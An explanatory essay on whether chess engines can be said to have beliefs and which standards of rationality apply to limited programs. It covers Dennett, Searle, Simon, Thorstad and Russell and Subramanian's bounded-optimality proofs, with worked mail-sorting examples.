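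### Are the beliefs only figures of speech?

The philosopher John Searle thought that this way of talking proved nothing about machines. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listing three. Searle told the story as an example of exaggerated claims for computers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that people speak metaphorically when they say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and that they are extending its makers' purposes to the door. He later distinguished a thirsty person's intentionality from the "as-if" kind that we give to a lawn when we call it thirsty. If the as-if kind were enough for a mind, he argued, everything would have one, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest route.

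This objection does not affect the predictions. Dennett had already said that one could call the computer's states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still predict the same next move. Searle denied that a successful prediction shows that the machine has anything that deserves to be called a belief.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett answered the broader charge that beliefs are useful fictions. He compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that nobody could find by taking an object apart, but which belong to a good description of real forces. To explain when a pattern is real, he used pictures made of 900 black and white dots, in which varying amounts of random noise obscure five black bars. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, a much shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. As the noise increases,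 the list grows until the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought of that description.

Chess moves can be treated in the same way. Picking out one of 30 legal moves takes log<sub>2</sub> 30 bits, or about 4.9. If the intentional stance reduces the candidates to three, it takes about 1.6. For one player's 40 moves in a game, the totals are

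$$40\log_2 30 \approx 196 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 40\log_2 3 \approx 63 \text{ bits}.$$

This doesn't count the extra description needed to list exceptions and explain how to find the three reasonable moves, though that explanation needs to be given only once for any number of games. A description of the moves made by Shannon's random mover can't be shortened in this way. "Stockfish plays to win" therefore describes a pattern in the moves themselves, and not just a habit of the person watching.

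Saying that water seeks the easiest way down also shortens the description of a stream, so Dennett can't use compression alone to distinguish Stockfish from Searle's water. His earlier advice works better, because he recommended the intentional stance only where the physical and design stances are impractical, and physics can easily predict how a stone falls. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully translate its physical states into that pattern. Other researchers use Bayesian calculations to compare explanations based on goals with explanations based on mechanisms.

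Newell's position was bolder than Dennett's. He held that the knowledge level is as real as anything else, not merely a point of view. His reason was that only some systems have a knowledge level, just as only some electronic circuits can be described as sets of logic gates.

Searle could grant all of this and still say that the engine believes nothing. Stich supported that suspicion with one of Dennett's own examples. Dennett conceded that if we discovered that some "people" were puppets that Martians operated by remote control, it would upset our view of them as believers. Yet we could predict the puppets from the intentional stance as well as before. So having beliefs apparently means more than being predictable in this way, at least when we talk about people. Such predictability is enough for the descriptive claim that one can treat Stockfish's moves as the pursuit of a win under limits.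 It doesn't support the general-goal claim, because the pattern is only in chess moves.

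## Which standards of rationality can a program be held to, and how do their verdicts differ?

Suppose a chess engine has ten seconds for each move. It uses all ten and plays a rook move that keeps a small advantage. With an hour to search, it would have sacrificed a knight instead. Saying that the engine wants to win assumes that it is rational to some degree, but doesn't settle whether the rook move was rational. At least seven standards could settle that. Their verdicts differ, partly because some apply to the move and others to the search or the program behind it.

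### When thinking costs nothing

*Perfect rationality* means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, given the information the agent has. Russell and Subramanian trace the idea to Aristotle's ethics, and its formal version to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1930s and 1940s. A perfectly rational agent acts on its own beliefs and need not be omniscient, so a perfectly rational poker player can still lose to a hidden card. But the standard ignores the time and memory that computation requires, which makes it extremely demanding in chess, where the rules and the position determine the result of best play.

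The rook move may still be rational by this standard. If both moves lead to a forced win, they are equally good. The hour-long search produces a better estimate than the ten-second one, but it is still an estimate. To call the rook move irrational, we would have to know that it lowers the expected result, and in most positions nobody knows that.

*Calculative rationality* removes the deadline. A calculatively rational program eventually returns the move that would have been right when it began. Shannon's imaginary machine that searches to the end of the game has this property, although it would never finish in practice. Russell and Subramanian think that AI researchers had mostly pursued this standard, designing programs that were right in principle and then using shortcuts and approximations to get as close as possible to perfect rationality. Our engine meets the standard if it would eventually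 find the right move when nobody stopped it. A program that searches ever deeper and discards nothing would meet it. Stockfish discards moves, so someone would have to show that it eventually goes back to the ones that matter.

### When thinking has a price

The statistician I. J. Good proposed *type II rationality* in 1971, defining it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". AI researchers also call it *metalevel rationality*, because the agent has to choose its computations as well as its action. Good applied the idea to chess programs. For an engine with a fixed limit of ten seconds, Russell and Subramanian take it to mean that the engine runs whichever search selects the best move, out of all those it could complete in that time.

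The rook move probably does little better by this standard than by perfect rationality, though the standard sounds more forgiving. The engine needs an hour to find the knight sacrifice because it examines a huge number of other positions. There may be a ten-second search that goes almost straight to the sacrifice, and if such a search exists, the engine has failed. Russell and Subramanian expect that a type II agent would usually play the same move as a perfectly rational one. They call the agreement "accidental", since further search might make the agent abandon the move.

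The engine must also use computation to work out which search to carry out. Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) illustrates the problem with retirement savings. You can decide how much to save, or first decide how to make that decision, or first decide how to choose a method for making it, and each extra level of thought takes more time and effort. Good suggested a simple rule for controlling a chess program's search. Russell and Subramanian describe the rule as nearly practical but far from optimal.

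*Bounded optimality* avoids this regress by judging whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run would score better in the same task environment. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz was using the term by 1987, and Russell and Subramanian later developed a formal theory of it. Although no program can carry out the ideal search in every position, some program must do best overall, and that program might well play the rook move here.

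*Satisficing* means accepting the first option that meets a preset level of quality, the "aspiration level". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) gave the example of a house seller who must accept or reject each offer before the next arrives. The seller sets an acceptable price, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it.

Simon thought that chess players choose many of their moves by looking for one that leads to a *clearly* won position whatever the opponent replies. Many positions are won without being clearly won, so a player will overlook some wins, but one clear win is enough. Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10<sup>24</sup> variations, and his method left fewer than 100 to examine.

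Stockfish goes on looking for a better move after it has found a good one, so it doesn't choose like this. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to make a hard decision computable. One is to simplify the problem until the best answer can be calculated. The other is to keep more of the real problem and accept an answer that is good enough. A chess engine mainly does the first, looking for the best move in a simplified game that stops at the search depth and ends in an estimated score. We can still judge the rook move by an aspiration level, but somebody has to set one. The move passes if the level is "keep an advantage" and fails if it is "win a piece".

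### Coherent preferences and suitable surroundings

Sosis and Bishop (2013), in *Rationality*, divide theories of rationality into those that require reasoning to follow certain rules and those that require it to have good consequences. *Coherence* belongs with the rules. It requires that an agent's preferences do not defeat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out a version that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, with three axioms about *prospects*, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities:

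- **Ordering:** the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it ranks *P* at least as high as *Q*, and *Q* at least as high as *R*, it ranks *P* at least as high as *R*.
- **Continuity:** if *Q* lies between *P* and *R*, some gamble between *P* and *R* is exactly as good as *Q*. With normal chess scoring, a certain draw is as good as an even chance of winning or losing.
- **Independence:** if *P* is at least as good as *Q*, mixing both with the same chance of *R* doesn't reverse the ranking.

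If an agent's preferences satisfy all three, there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks prospects by their expected utility.

Our engine gives every move a number, so its ranking can't be circular. After an hour it will rank the knight sacrifice higher, but this doesn't violate the axioms, which apply only to preferences held at the same time. So the rook move passes, at least on the ordering of moves. This is a weak test, because an engine that consistently preferred losing to drawing and drawing to winning would pass too.

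The engine fails a stricter form of coherence, *logical omniscience*, because it doesn't know everything that the rules of chess imply about the rook move. Subjective probability theory requires logical omniscience. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, noted in 1967 that it would therefore require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

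*Ecological rationality*, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has championed, depends on how well a strategy suits the environment where the agent uses it. Gigerenzer's group studies simple rules such as *take-the-best*. To guess which of two cities is larger, you go through the clues from most to least reliable and stop at the first one that distinguishes the cities. If only one has a team in the top football league, you choose that city and ignore the remaining clues. Early tests found that this rule predicted new cases better than linear regression, especially when there were few examples to learn from. Critics later found that standard machine-learning methods did just as well as take-the-best.

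A chess engine that discards most moves also ignores information on purpose. Suppose it puts off examining knight sacrifices because they rarely work. That rule might be ecologically rational in ordinary games but not in a book of chess puzzles, where sacrifices often work.

### Seven verdicts on the rook move

| Standard | What it applies to | Verdict on the rook move | Further fact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
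| Perfect rationality | The move | Irrational if it lowers the expected result | The true value of both moves |
| Calculative rationality | The program's eventual answer | Excusable if the engine would get the answer right in the end | What the same program would play with unlimited time |
| Type II rationality | The search for this move | Irrational if a better ten-second search was possible | What other ten-second searches would have found |
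| Satisficing | The point at which the search may stop | Rational if the move is good enough | The aspiration level |
| Bounded optimality | The program | Acceptable if no rival program does better overall | How rival programs score on the same machine |
| Coherence | The engine's preferences | Rational, unless coherence includes logical omniscience | How the engine ranks other options at that moment |
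| Ecological rationality | The fit between strategy and environment | Rational if the search strategy works well where the engine plays | Which positions and opponents it meets |

Only perfect rationality applies directly to the move. For most of the other standards, we have to decide whether a good way of choosing makes the resulting choice rational. Simon thought it did, and called behaviour "procedurally rational" when it results from appropriate deliberation. The economist Frank Knight had similarly written in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when thinking is more trouble than it is worth.

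Thorstad rejects both answers and judges the choice and the method separately. In his example, someone looking for a hotel takes the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She may turn down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and end up in a barely adequate one. Thorstad thinks her method can be rational while her booking is irrational. The effort she saved counts in favour of the method but doesn't improve the room. He adds that people who see such a mistake usually want to change their choice.

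Our engine would also change its choice if it had the hour. Thorstad's view fits the way chess players talk, since they can call a move a mistake without thinking less of the engine that played it. But we still need to know the rook move's true value to judge the move, and we need to compare searches or programs to judge how the engine chose it.

### Four disciplines and their exceptions

The meaning of "rational" also varies between the four disciplines that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compare. In AI, rationality usually means achieving the best expected outcome. Economists also talk about maximising utility, but put more weight on consistent preferences. Philosophers tend to ask whether a belief or action is justified. Some psychologists follow Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in studying how people depart from logic and probability, while others side with Gigerenzer and argue that people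 reason rationally given their limited knowledge, attention and computing power. An engine that found the knight sacrifice only because of a bug in its scoring would have behaved rationally by the usual test in AI, but a philosopher might say it had no good reason for the move.

For their own survey of irrational behaviour, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi adopt perfect rationality as the yardstick. They then describe four kinds of behaviour that depart from it but can be the best thing to do in the right circumstances:

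- bounded rationality, when resources are limited
- random behaviour, for example during learning
- strategies that give up some expected profit to limit losses
- human biases in artificial agents, which can help in dealing with people.

Random exploration is the clearest example. A program that learns which chess opening to play from its own results might have won 50 of 100 games with opening A and lost both of its games with opening B. If it always picks the opening with the better record, it will never play B again, even if B would win 60% of games in the long run. A common remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the program chooses at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the opening with the better record. If ε is 0.1, the program plays B in about one game in 20, so B's record can recover.

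Each of those games looks like a mistake if we consider only its own expected result. If the utility function includes future games, trying B may have the highest expected utility, in which case it is perfectly rational. Choosing B *at random* is harder to justify. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an argument by the philosopher Thomas Icard that randomising can make sense when working out the best action takes a lot of computation or memory is finite. None of this would justify a random move by Stockfish in a tournament, because the engine doesn't learn from the result.

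More surprisingly, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classify loss-limiting strategies as departures from rationality. Their main example is *maximin*, the rule of preparing for the opponent's most damaging reply, which chess engines have followed since Shannon. A program that follows it can miss out on points against a weak opponent, who might have fallen into a trap that a strong one would see. But Simon listed the same rule in 1955 among the "classical" concepts of rationality, alongside maximising expected utility. The two papers therefore disagree about whether a chess engine's basic reasoning is rational.

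Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish all four kinds from *perceived* irrationality, where the observer is wrong about the goal. An engine that plays weak moves to give a beginner a chance would look irrational to someone who thought it was trying to win. They think much of language models' apparent irrationality is of this sort.

### Is bounded rationality a kind of irrationality?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi admit that most people regard bounded rationality as rational, but say they include it only because it deviates from perfect rationality. The economist Gary Becker set a precedent in 1962 by using "irrational" for any deviation from utility maximisation. Simon remarked in a footnote to his Nobel lecture that what he called bounded rationality was "irrationality" in Becker's terms.

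In 1955 Herbert Simon wanted to replace the perfect rationality of economic theory with "a kind of rational behavior" that real organisms have the information and computing power to carry out. The economist Kenneth Arrow later held that boundedly rational procedures are fully optimal once we account for the resources that computation uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now think of bounded rationality as some form of optimisation under constraints. Gigerenzer objects because he doubts that optimisation is the right standard. Russell and Subramanian associate Simon's bounded rationality mainly with satisficing, and treat bounded optimality as a separate idea. So a "boundedly rational" chess engine could be one that falls short of perfect play, settles for good enough moves, or does as well as its machine allows, depending on the definition.

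The choice of standard affects how we judge a narrow program. In Becker's usage, Stockfish is irrational when it misses a short forced mate and loses the game as a result, so it looks like a defective agent. Stockfish occasionally misses such mates because it discards some moves, but it would play much worse overall if it stopped doing so. If we treat bounded rationality as a kind of rationality, Stockfish can therefore be a sound program for a limited machine despite these misses.

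A program isn't rational just because it works within limits. Simon allowed that the shortcuts organisms use may not be the best available even at their level of computing power. So before we praise a chess engine as boundedly rational, we need some evidence of how other methods would have done on the same computer.

Becker's usage doesn't require that comparison, but it covers almost everything. Russell and Subramanian point out that perfectly rational agents do not exist in any non-trivial environment. Physics supports this, since erasing even one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so no physical system can compute without using energy. If "irrational" means "less than perfectly rational", both Stockfish and Shannon's random mover are irrational, and we need degrees of irrationality to distinguish them.

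Part of this dispute goes away if we separate a standard of correctness from advice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct, but they are not instructions for teaching children to add. Similarly, we can judge a chess move by its true value, while the advice we give a programmer depends on the machine. We can then agree that Stockfish should have played the mate and that nobody should rewrite the engine to make sure it always does. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call the engine irrational, which matters because most people will hear that word as a criticism of the program.

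### If the standard is a choice, does "irrational" mean anything?

A sceptic could say that the word "rational" is useless if we can apply or withdraw it by switching standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lends this view some support. After describing seven meanings of rationality, it compares the loose use of "irrational" to the Victorian diagnosis of "the vapors". It suggests dropping talk of rationality altogether, or at least requiring people to say what they are evaluating and by which standard. Schurz and Hertwig have a related worry that psychologists often judge reasoning by norms based on a priori intuitions, and they want a new foundation for defining rational cognition.

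There is evidence that an unnoticed change of standard can mislead researchers. Earlier studies had found that people are close to optimal at controlling their movements but poor at choosing between gambles. In 2013 Jarvstad and colleagues compared three tasks: touching targets of different sizes on a screen, accepting or rejecting approximate answers to sums, and choosing between gambles with stated probabilities. After controlling for other differences between the tasks, they found that most of the gap came from how researchers had scored performance. People did well on both movements and gambles by the standard normally used for movements, and badly on both by the standard normally used for gambles.

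The usual reply to the sceptic is that the purpose of an assessment limits which standards make sense. Suppose 20 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent, and a program labels all 1,000 as legitimate. It is right 98% of the time but catches no fraud, so somebody who wants to catch fraud can't sensibly judge it by overall accuracy.

The same goes for our engine. A player choosing a program for a tournament with ten seconds per move should care about its results under those conditions, and one rook move hardly matters. An analyst looking for the best move in the position should care about the move itself and has good reason to let the engine run for an hour. A programmer looking for bugs might want to know whether the engine would *ever* find the knight sacrifice, which is a question about calculative rationality.

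This reply is mostly convincing, but a purpose doesn't always pick out a single standard. The tournament player could use either ecological rationality or bounded optimality, and a search strategy can suit the tournament well even when a better program exists for the same machine. A purpose can also leave open which of a person's choices to judge. Thorstad describes a mother who is so busy working out how to feed and educate her children that she borrows too much, and her family loses its home. Someone who thinks it unfair for people to become homeless unless their own irrational choices caused it still has to decide whether to judge the loan, which was a mistake, or the way she divided her attention, which may have been the best she could do.

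Even so, once we have chosen a standard, the facts in the last column of the table determine the verdict. Some behaviour also does badly by almost any standard. If an engine has found mate in one, has plenty of time left and resigns, its choice could count as rational only by the standard of coherence, and only if the engine consistently preferred losing.

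## When is a specialised program the best that a limited machine can run?

A chess engine is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would score better in the same task environment. Nobody has proved this of Stockfish, but in 1995 Russell and Subramanian proved it of a much simpler program that sorts mail. They first had to define exactly what a machine is and what it means to run a program on one. Under those definitions, a program with a single skill can be the best one for its machine and task environment.

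### The behaviours a machine can produce

Russell and Subramanian treat a physical agent as a program *l* running on an *architecture* *M*. The architecture is the machine itself, including its connections to the outside world, and it can run a finite set of programs, written 𝓛<sub>M</sub>. At each tick of the clock, it takes the program *l*, the program's internal state *i* and the latest percept *o*. It returns an updated state *i*′ and an action *a*:

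$$M(l,i,o)=(i',a)$$

A machine can execute only a limited number of instructions in one tick, so its action is often to do nothing. A chess engine, for example, makes no move while it is still searching. Over time, a program *l* running on a machine *M* produces a policy, *Agent*(*l*, *M*). *Feasible*(*M*) is the set of policies that at least one program can produce on *M*.

A policy can be computable without being feasible. It is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible only if some program gives that output at the right moment. Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with a personal computer that plays tournament games against human grandmasters. The perfectly rational player is the policy that would score the most points if we ignored the machine:

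$$f_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{f}\,V(f,\mathbf{E})$$

A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would run out of time long before it found the best move, so its actual policy would be to make no move and lose. Russell and Subramanian argue that no program for the computer has the policy *f*<sub>opt</sub>, so *f*<sub>opt</sub> is not in *Feasible*(*M*).

Bounded optimality avoids this problem by maximising over programs instead of policies:

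$$l_{\text{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when machine *M* runs program *l*. The bold **E** stands for a set of environments *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub> and so on, such as games against different opponents. The program's score in each one counts in proportion to that environment's probability:

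$$V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=p_1V(l,M,E_1)+p_2V(l,M,E_2)+\dots$$

Because the utility function sits outside the agent, an engine with no representation of winning would still be *l*<sub>opt</sub> if its games went best.

### A machine that sorts mail

The mail sorter scans the address on each letter and sends it to a bin. The next letter's arrival sets the deadline, because the machine jams if the previous letter is still there. In the model, a signal announces each arrival, so the machine can always act just in time. A letter is worth 1 in the correct bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, which is worth at least as much as a mistake.

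The machine has several procedures, or *rules*, for reading addresses, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a run time *t* and a quality *q*, which is the probability that it picks the correct bin. A program is an ordered list of rules. The machine runs them one after another on the same letter until the deadline arrives or the list ends, and then follows the finished rule with the highest *q*.

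Russell and Subramanian prove that if the deadline is known in advance, the best program consists of a single rule, the highest-quality one that can finish in time. The machine follows only one recommendation in the end, so running other rules first can only delay the rule that produces it.

In one example, three rules have quality and run time in seconds of (0.2, 2), (0.5, 5) and (0.7, 7). With a deadline of six seconds, the best program is the second rule alone. With a deadline of seven seconds, it is the third rule alone. Running the first rule and then the second would also take seven seconds, but would reach a quality of only 0.5.

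A single rule is also enough if there is no deadline but each second used subtracts a fixed amount *c* from the score. The best rule is then the one with the highest *q* − *ct*. If *c* is 0.05, the three rules score 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest is best. If *c* is more than 0.1, all three score below zero.

### When the deadline is uncertain

Real letters don't arrive on a fixed schedule. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A rule running alone then scores its quality multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time. For the second and third rules, this gives

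$$0.5\times\left(1-\tfrac{5}{10}\right)=0.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\times\left(1-\tfrac{7}{10}\right)=0.21.$$

If the letter may arrive at any moment in the next 20 seconds instead, the scores are

$$0.5\times\left(1-\tfrac{5}{20}\right)=0.375\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7\times\left(1-\tfrac{7}{20}\right)=0.455.$$

The table adds the other rule and two longer programs.

| Program | Deadline within 10 seconds | Deadline within 20 seconds |
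|---|---|---|
| First rule alone | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Second rule alone | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Third rule alone | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| First rule, then second | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| All three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The longer deadline reverses the ranking of the second and third rules, although the rules and the machine are the same. Somebody who inspected the sorter and its code but didn't know the timing of the mail couldn't tell which program was best.

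None of the longer programs beats the best single rule in this example, because the quality of each rule is exactly proportional to its run time. Running a quick rule first therefore gains as much from having an early answer as it loses by delaying the slower rule. A longer program can beat the best single rule if the quick rule's quality is higher in proportion to its run time than the slower rule's. If the first rule had a quality of 0.4, for example, running it before the third would raise the score for the 20-second deadline from 0.455 to 0.525.

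Russell and Subramanian expected a real sorter to show diminishing returns of this kind. They simulated 40 networks with run times *t* from 1 to 40 and accuracy 1 − *e*<sup>−0.9*t*</sup>. The best list of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the list did about 7% better on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The plausible policy of picking a network with a 90% chance of finishing did poorly when letters arrived quickly.

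Russell and Subramanian show that, to find the best list, we need only consider lists whose networks are in increasing order of quality, but 40 networks still allow 2<sup>40</sup> such lists, or about a trillion. They use dynamic programming, which builds the best long lists from the best shorter ones and reduces the work to on the order of a million steps.

### Specialists and generalists

The sorter does nothing but sort mail, and we can use an invented example to see when such narrowness pays. Suppose a machine has room for only one of two programs. The specialist scores 0.9 on mail and 0 on everything else, while the generalist scores 0.7 on every task. If a share *p* of the tasks is mail, the specialist is better when

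$$0.9\,p>0.7,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac{0.7}{0.9}\approx 0.78.$$

With 80% mail, the specialist wins by 0.72 to 0.70. With 75%, it loses by 0.675 to 0.70.

The result also depends on the machine. If it could hold both programs and reliably tell mail from other tasks, the combination would score 0.86 when 80% of tasks are mail, beating either program alone. So a shortage of memory can make the specialist the best choice. But if every task is mail, the combination only ties with the specialist, so there is no reason to use extra memory for general abilities.

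A narrow program can therefore be bounded-optimal without having general goals or abilities. Tournament chess is like the case where every task is mail. An engine that could also answer email would score no higher for it, and would play worse if the email code used memory that the search needed. Showing that a program is the best a limited machine could run for its task does not support the claim that the program has a general goal and lacks only resources or options. Even a proof that some engine was *l*<sub>opt</sub> for tournament chess would not show what the engine would do with more actions or in another environment.

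*General agents contain world models* (2025) uses "bounded" differently. There, a bounded agent must achieve a range of goals with a failure rate limited relative to the best possible agent's. The specialist sorter would fail this test if the range included anything besides mail, even if it were the best program for its machine.

### Is every program optimal for something?

A critic might object that bounded optimality is too easy to achieve, because any program is optimal for some choice of machine, environment and utility function. Shannon's random mover, which picks its chess moves by chance, is optimal if the utility function gives every game the same score. It is also optimal on a machine that can run no other program.

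Calling a program bounded-optimal is uninformative unless we name the environment, the utility function and the class of machines. Russell and Subramanian specify all three before they look for a program, and most programs are then not bounded-optimal. If letters arrive within 10 seconds, for example, the third rule scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.25, so the third is not bounded-optimal, even though it would suit slower mail. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) similarly fixes the goal, the boundary of the system, its storage and the method of counting work before comparing systems.

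The objection is harder to answer when people disagree about what belongs to the machine. Russell and Subramanian's proof covers only programs that are fixed lists of rules. Another program might check how clearly an address was printed and stop early when it is easy to read. The same chip could perhaps run that program, and the proof doesn't rule out that it would do better. Similarly, Stockfish has far fewer rivals if we count its search method as part of the machine and let only its numerical settings vary than if we count only the processor and memory. An optimality claim is therefore stronger when it covers a wider class of programs, and a claim about a very narrow class may be true but of little value.

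### Programs that need only a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is also fragile, because a slightly faster processor might make a different program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor *k*, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine. In their worst-case version, this has to hold in all sufficiently complex environments:

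$$\exists k,n_0\;\forall l',n:\quad n>n_0\;\Rightarrow\;V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

Here *n* measures the complexity of an environment, and *V*\* is the program's lowest score in any environment of that complexity. The same value of *k* must work for environments of every complexity. Suppose a program sorts a list of *n* names by comparing every pair, which takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, while a rival needs only about *n* log *n*. As the lists get longer, the slower program needs an ever faster machine to keep up, so no single value of *k* is enough.

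This version doesn't apply directly to chess, because an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size. A second version uses the average score and drops *n*. It requires some judgement about *k*, because a hopeless program might pass if *k* could be any size. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that passed "unless *k* were enormous". A program that searches chess to the end would need a *k* of more than 10<sup>90</sup> to make even its first move in time.

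Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time as version 17 to match it in fast games and about 16 times as much in slower ones, which are more reasonable factors. This shows that the factor can depend on the time limit, but comparing only two programs doesn't show that either is asymptotically bounded-optimal.

Russell and Subramanian also construct a program that copes with many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a fixed deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. With the three mail rules, it does nothing at first, then runs the first rule twice, and then runs the third.

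This wastes some time, but a machine four times as fast always makes up for it. Suppose the deadline falls between 4 and 8 seconds. The program designed for 8 seconds is at least as good as anything that could finish by then, and the sequence up to and including it takes less than 16 seconds on the original machine. The faster machine finishes it in under 4 seconds, before the deadline. The same argument works for every later interval. Stockfish gains a similar advantage by repeating its search one half-move deeper each time, so that it has a reasonable move ready whenever time runs out.

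### How can anyone find the best program?

The mail sorter is unusual because we can find its best program efficiently. For programs in general, Sunehag describes a search that is certain to finish. We choose a maximum program length and a set of training tasks, each with a way to check answers. We test every program up to that length, alternating its steps with those of an exhaustive search that will eventually find an accepted answer, so the test ends even if the program never stops. We keep the program that needed the least total work, including checking answers and switching between the two procedures.

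One of the candidates leaves every task to the exhaustive search, so the winner never needs more work on the training tasks than that search does. But the method becomes impractical as the programs get longer, because there are about two million binary programs of up to 20 bits and more than 10<sup>30</sup> of up to 100 bits. Sunehag points out that a program that saves work on the training tasks may not save work on others.

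Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, show how serious that last problem can be. They prove that on some tasks the best policy within a tight time limit matches the optimal policy throughout training, but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer tasks. So a program can look optimal because its designers tested it only on short problems. In their experiments on 31 tasks, a small network that applied the same layer repeatedly usually did better with more repetitions. It also did better on longer, unfamiliar tasks than networks with up to five times as many parameters.

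Another approach is to learn the rules from experience and accept a program that is nearly optimal. Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on the loss for their simple machines. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is off by at most ε<sub>q</sub>, the resulting program falls short of the best one by no more than

$$\epsilon+2\epsilon_q.$$

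With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, for instance, it would lose at most 0.04. The guarantee holds only with high probability and only for programs built as lists of rules.

Designers have to divide up memory as well as time. *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a planning method based on tree search struggled to produce useful policies when memory was limited, but that neural networks came close to optimal performance when memory was allocated well. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) applies similar ideas to people. It models a learner as searching for a short program that reproduces a sequence, with limits on both the program's length and the processing available to find it. A good fit to human behaviour would support this description, but it wouldn't show that people use the best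 method their brains could run.

### Deciding how long to decide

An engine that first works out how best to search faces the *regress problem*, because it could also work out how best to make that choice, and so on without end. If it had to finish each level before starting the one below, it would never make a move.

Some theorists have tried to solve all the levels together by showing that they converge on a limit. Thorstad doubts that this helps, because the combined problem increasingly differs from any that a limited agent faces. At higher levels, the effort of deliberating grows quickly and the benefits shrink. He also cites a result by Philippe Mongin in which a solution exists only if the agent's method of deliberation ignores all evidence and returns the same action whatever the state of the world.

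The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that we stop at some level and accept a satisfactory option. Thorstad agrees that we should stop somewhere, but he doesn't think satisficing explains why. A satisficer must still set an aspiration level and choose the order in which to examine the options. One can deliberate about both, so the regress continues.

Thorstad's answer extends his separate verdicts on the hotel room and the method of choosing it. Choosing a move, choosing a search and choosing how to control the search are separate problems, each one level above the last. An agent faces only the problems in which it has options, which for most agents means the first few levels. The best solution to a twelfth-level problem may be not to think about it. An agent can solve the problem at one level without first solving those above it, so it never has to complete an infinite series.

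Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle to judge separately an answer, the reasoning behind it and the decision to trust that reasoning. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad thinks their answer and reasoning are irrational, but that their decision to trust quick reasoning may be rational. Checking every quick judgement would take too much effort, and anyone who checks only some will miss a few mistakes.

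Bounded optimality handles the regress differently, by judging the whole program. If an engine spends time thinking about how to think, that time comes off the same clock as the rest of its search. The engine is judged only on whether another program would have got better results, so it doesn't have to justify each search separately. Somebody still has to find the best program, and in the mail sorter example Russell and Subramanian do this before the first letter arrives. How long the designer should keep looking is a separate problem, in just the way Thorstad describes, and the answer doesn't affect which program is best for the machine.

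Researchers often treat the control of computation as a separate decision problem. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a standard version called a *meta-level Markov decision process*. The actions are computations, each computation updates what the agent knows, and the aim is to gain as much reward as possible with as little computation as possible. Solving this problem exactly can take more computation than it saves, so many systems use simpler methods.

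One simple method is to use a fixed test for when to stop computing. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) built a network that processes a situation repeatedly and acts once its action probabilities barely change between passes. In Boxoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the network succeeded about twice as often as a conventional one with 16 times as many parameters. In the puzzles it solved, it also used more passes when more pushes remained.

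Rusch and colleagues also prove that a program can need much less computation on average if it adjusts its running time to the input. They construct a series of tasks in which most situations are easy and a few are hard. For sufficiently large *n*, a program that always takes the same time needs more than *n*<sup>2</sup> steps on inputs of *n* + 1 bits, because it must allow enough time for the hardest case. An equally successful program that stops early on easy inputs needs, on average, only a number of steps proportional to *n*, so its advantage grows without limit as *n* increases.

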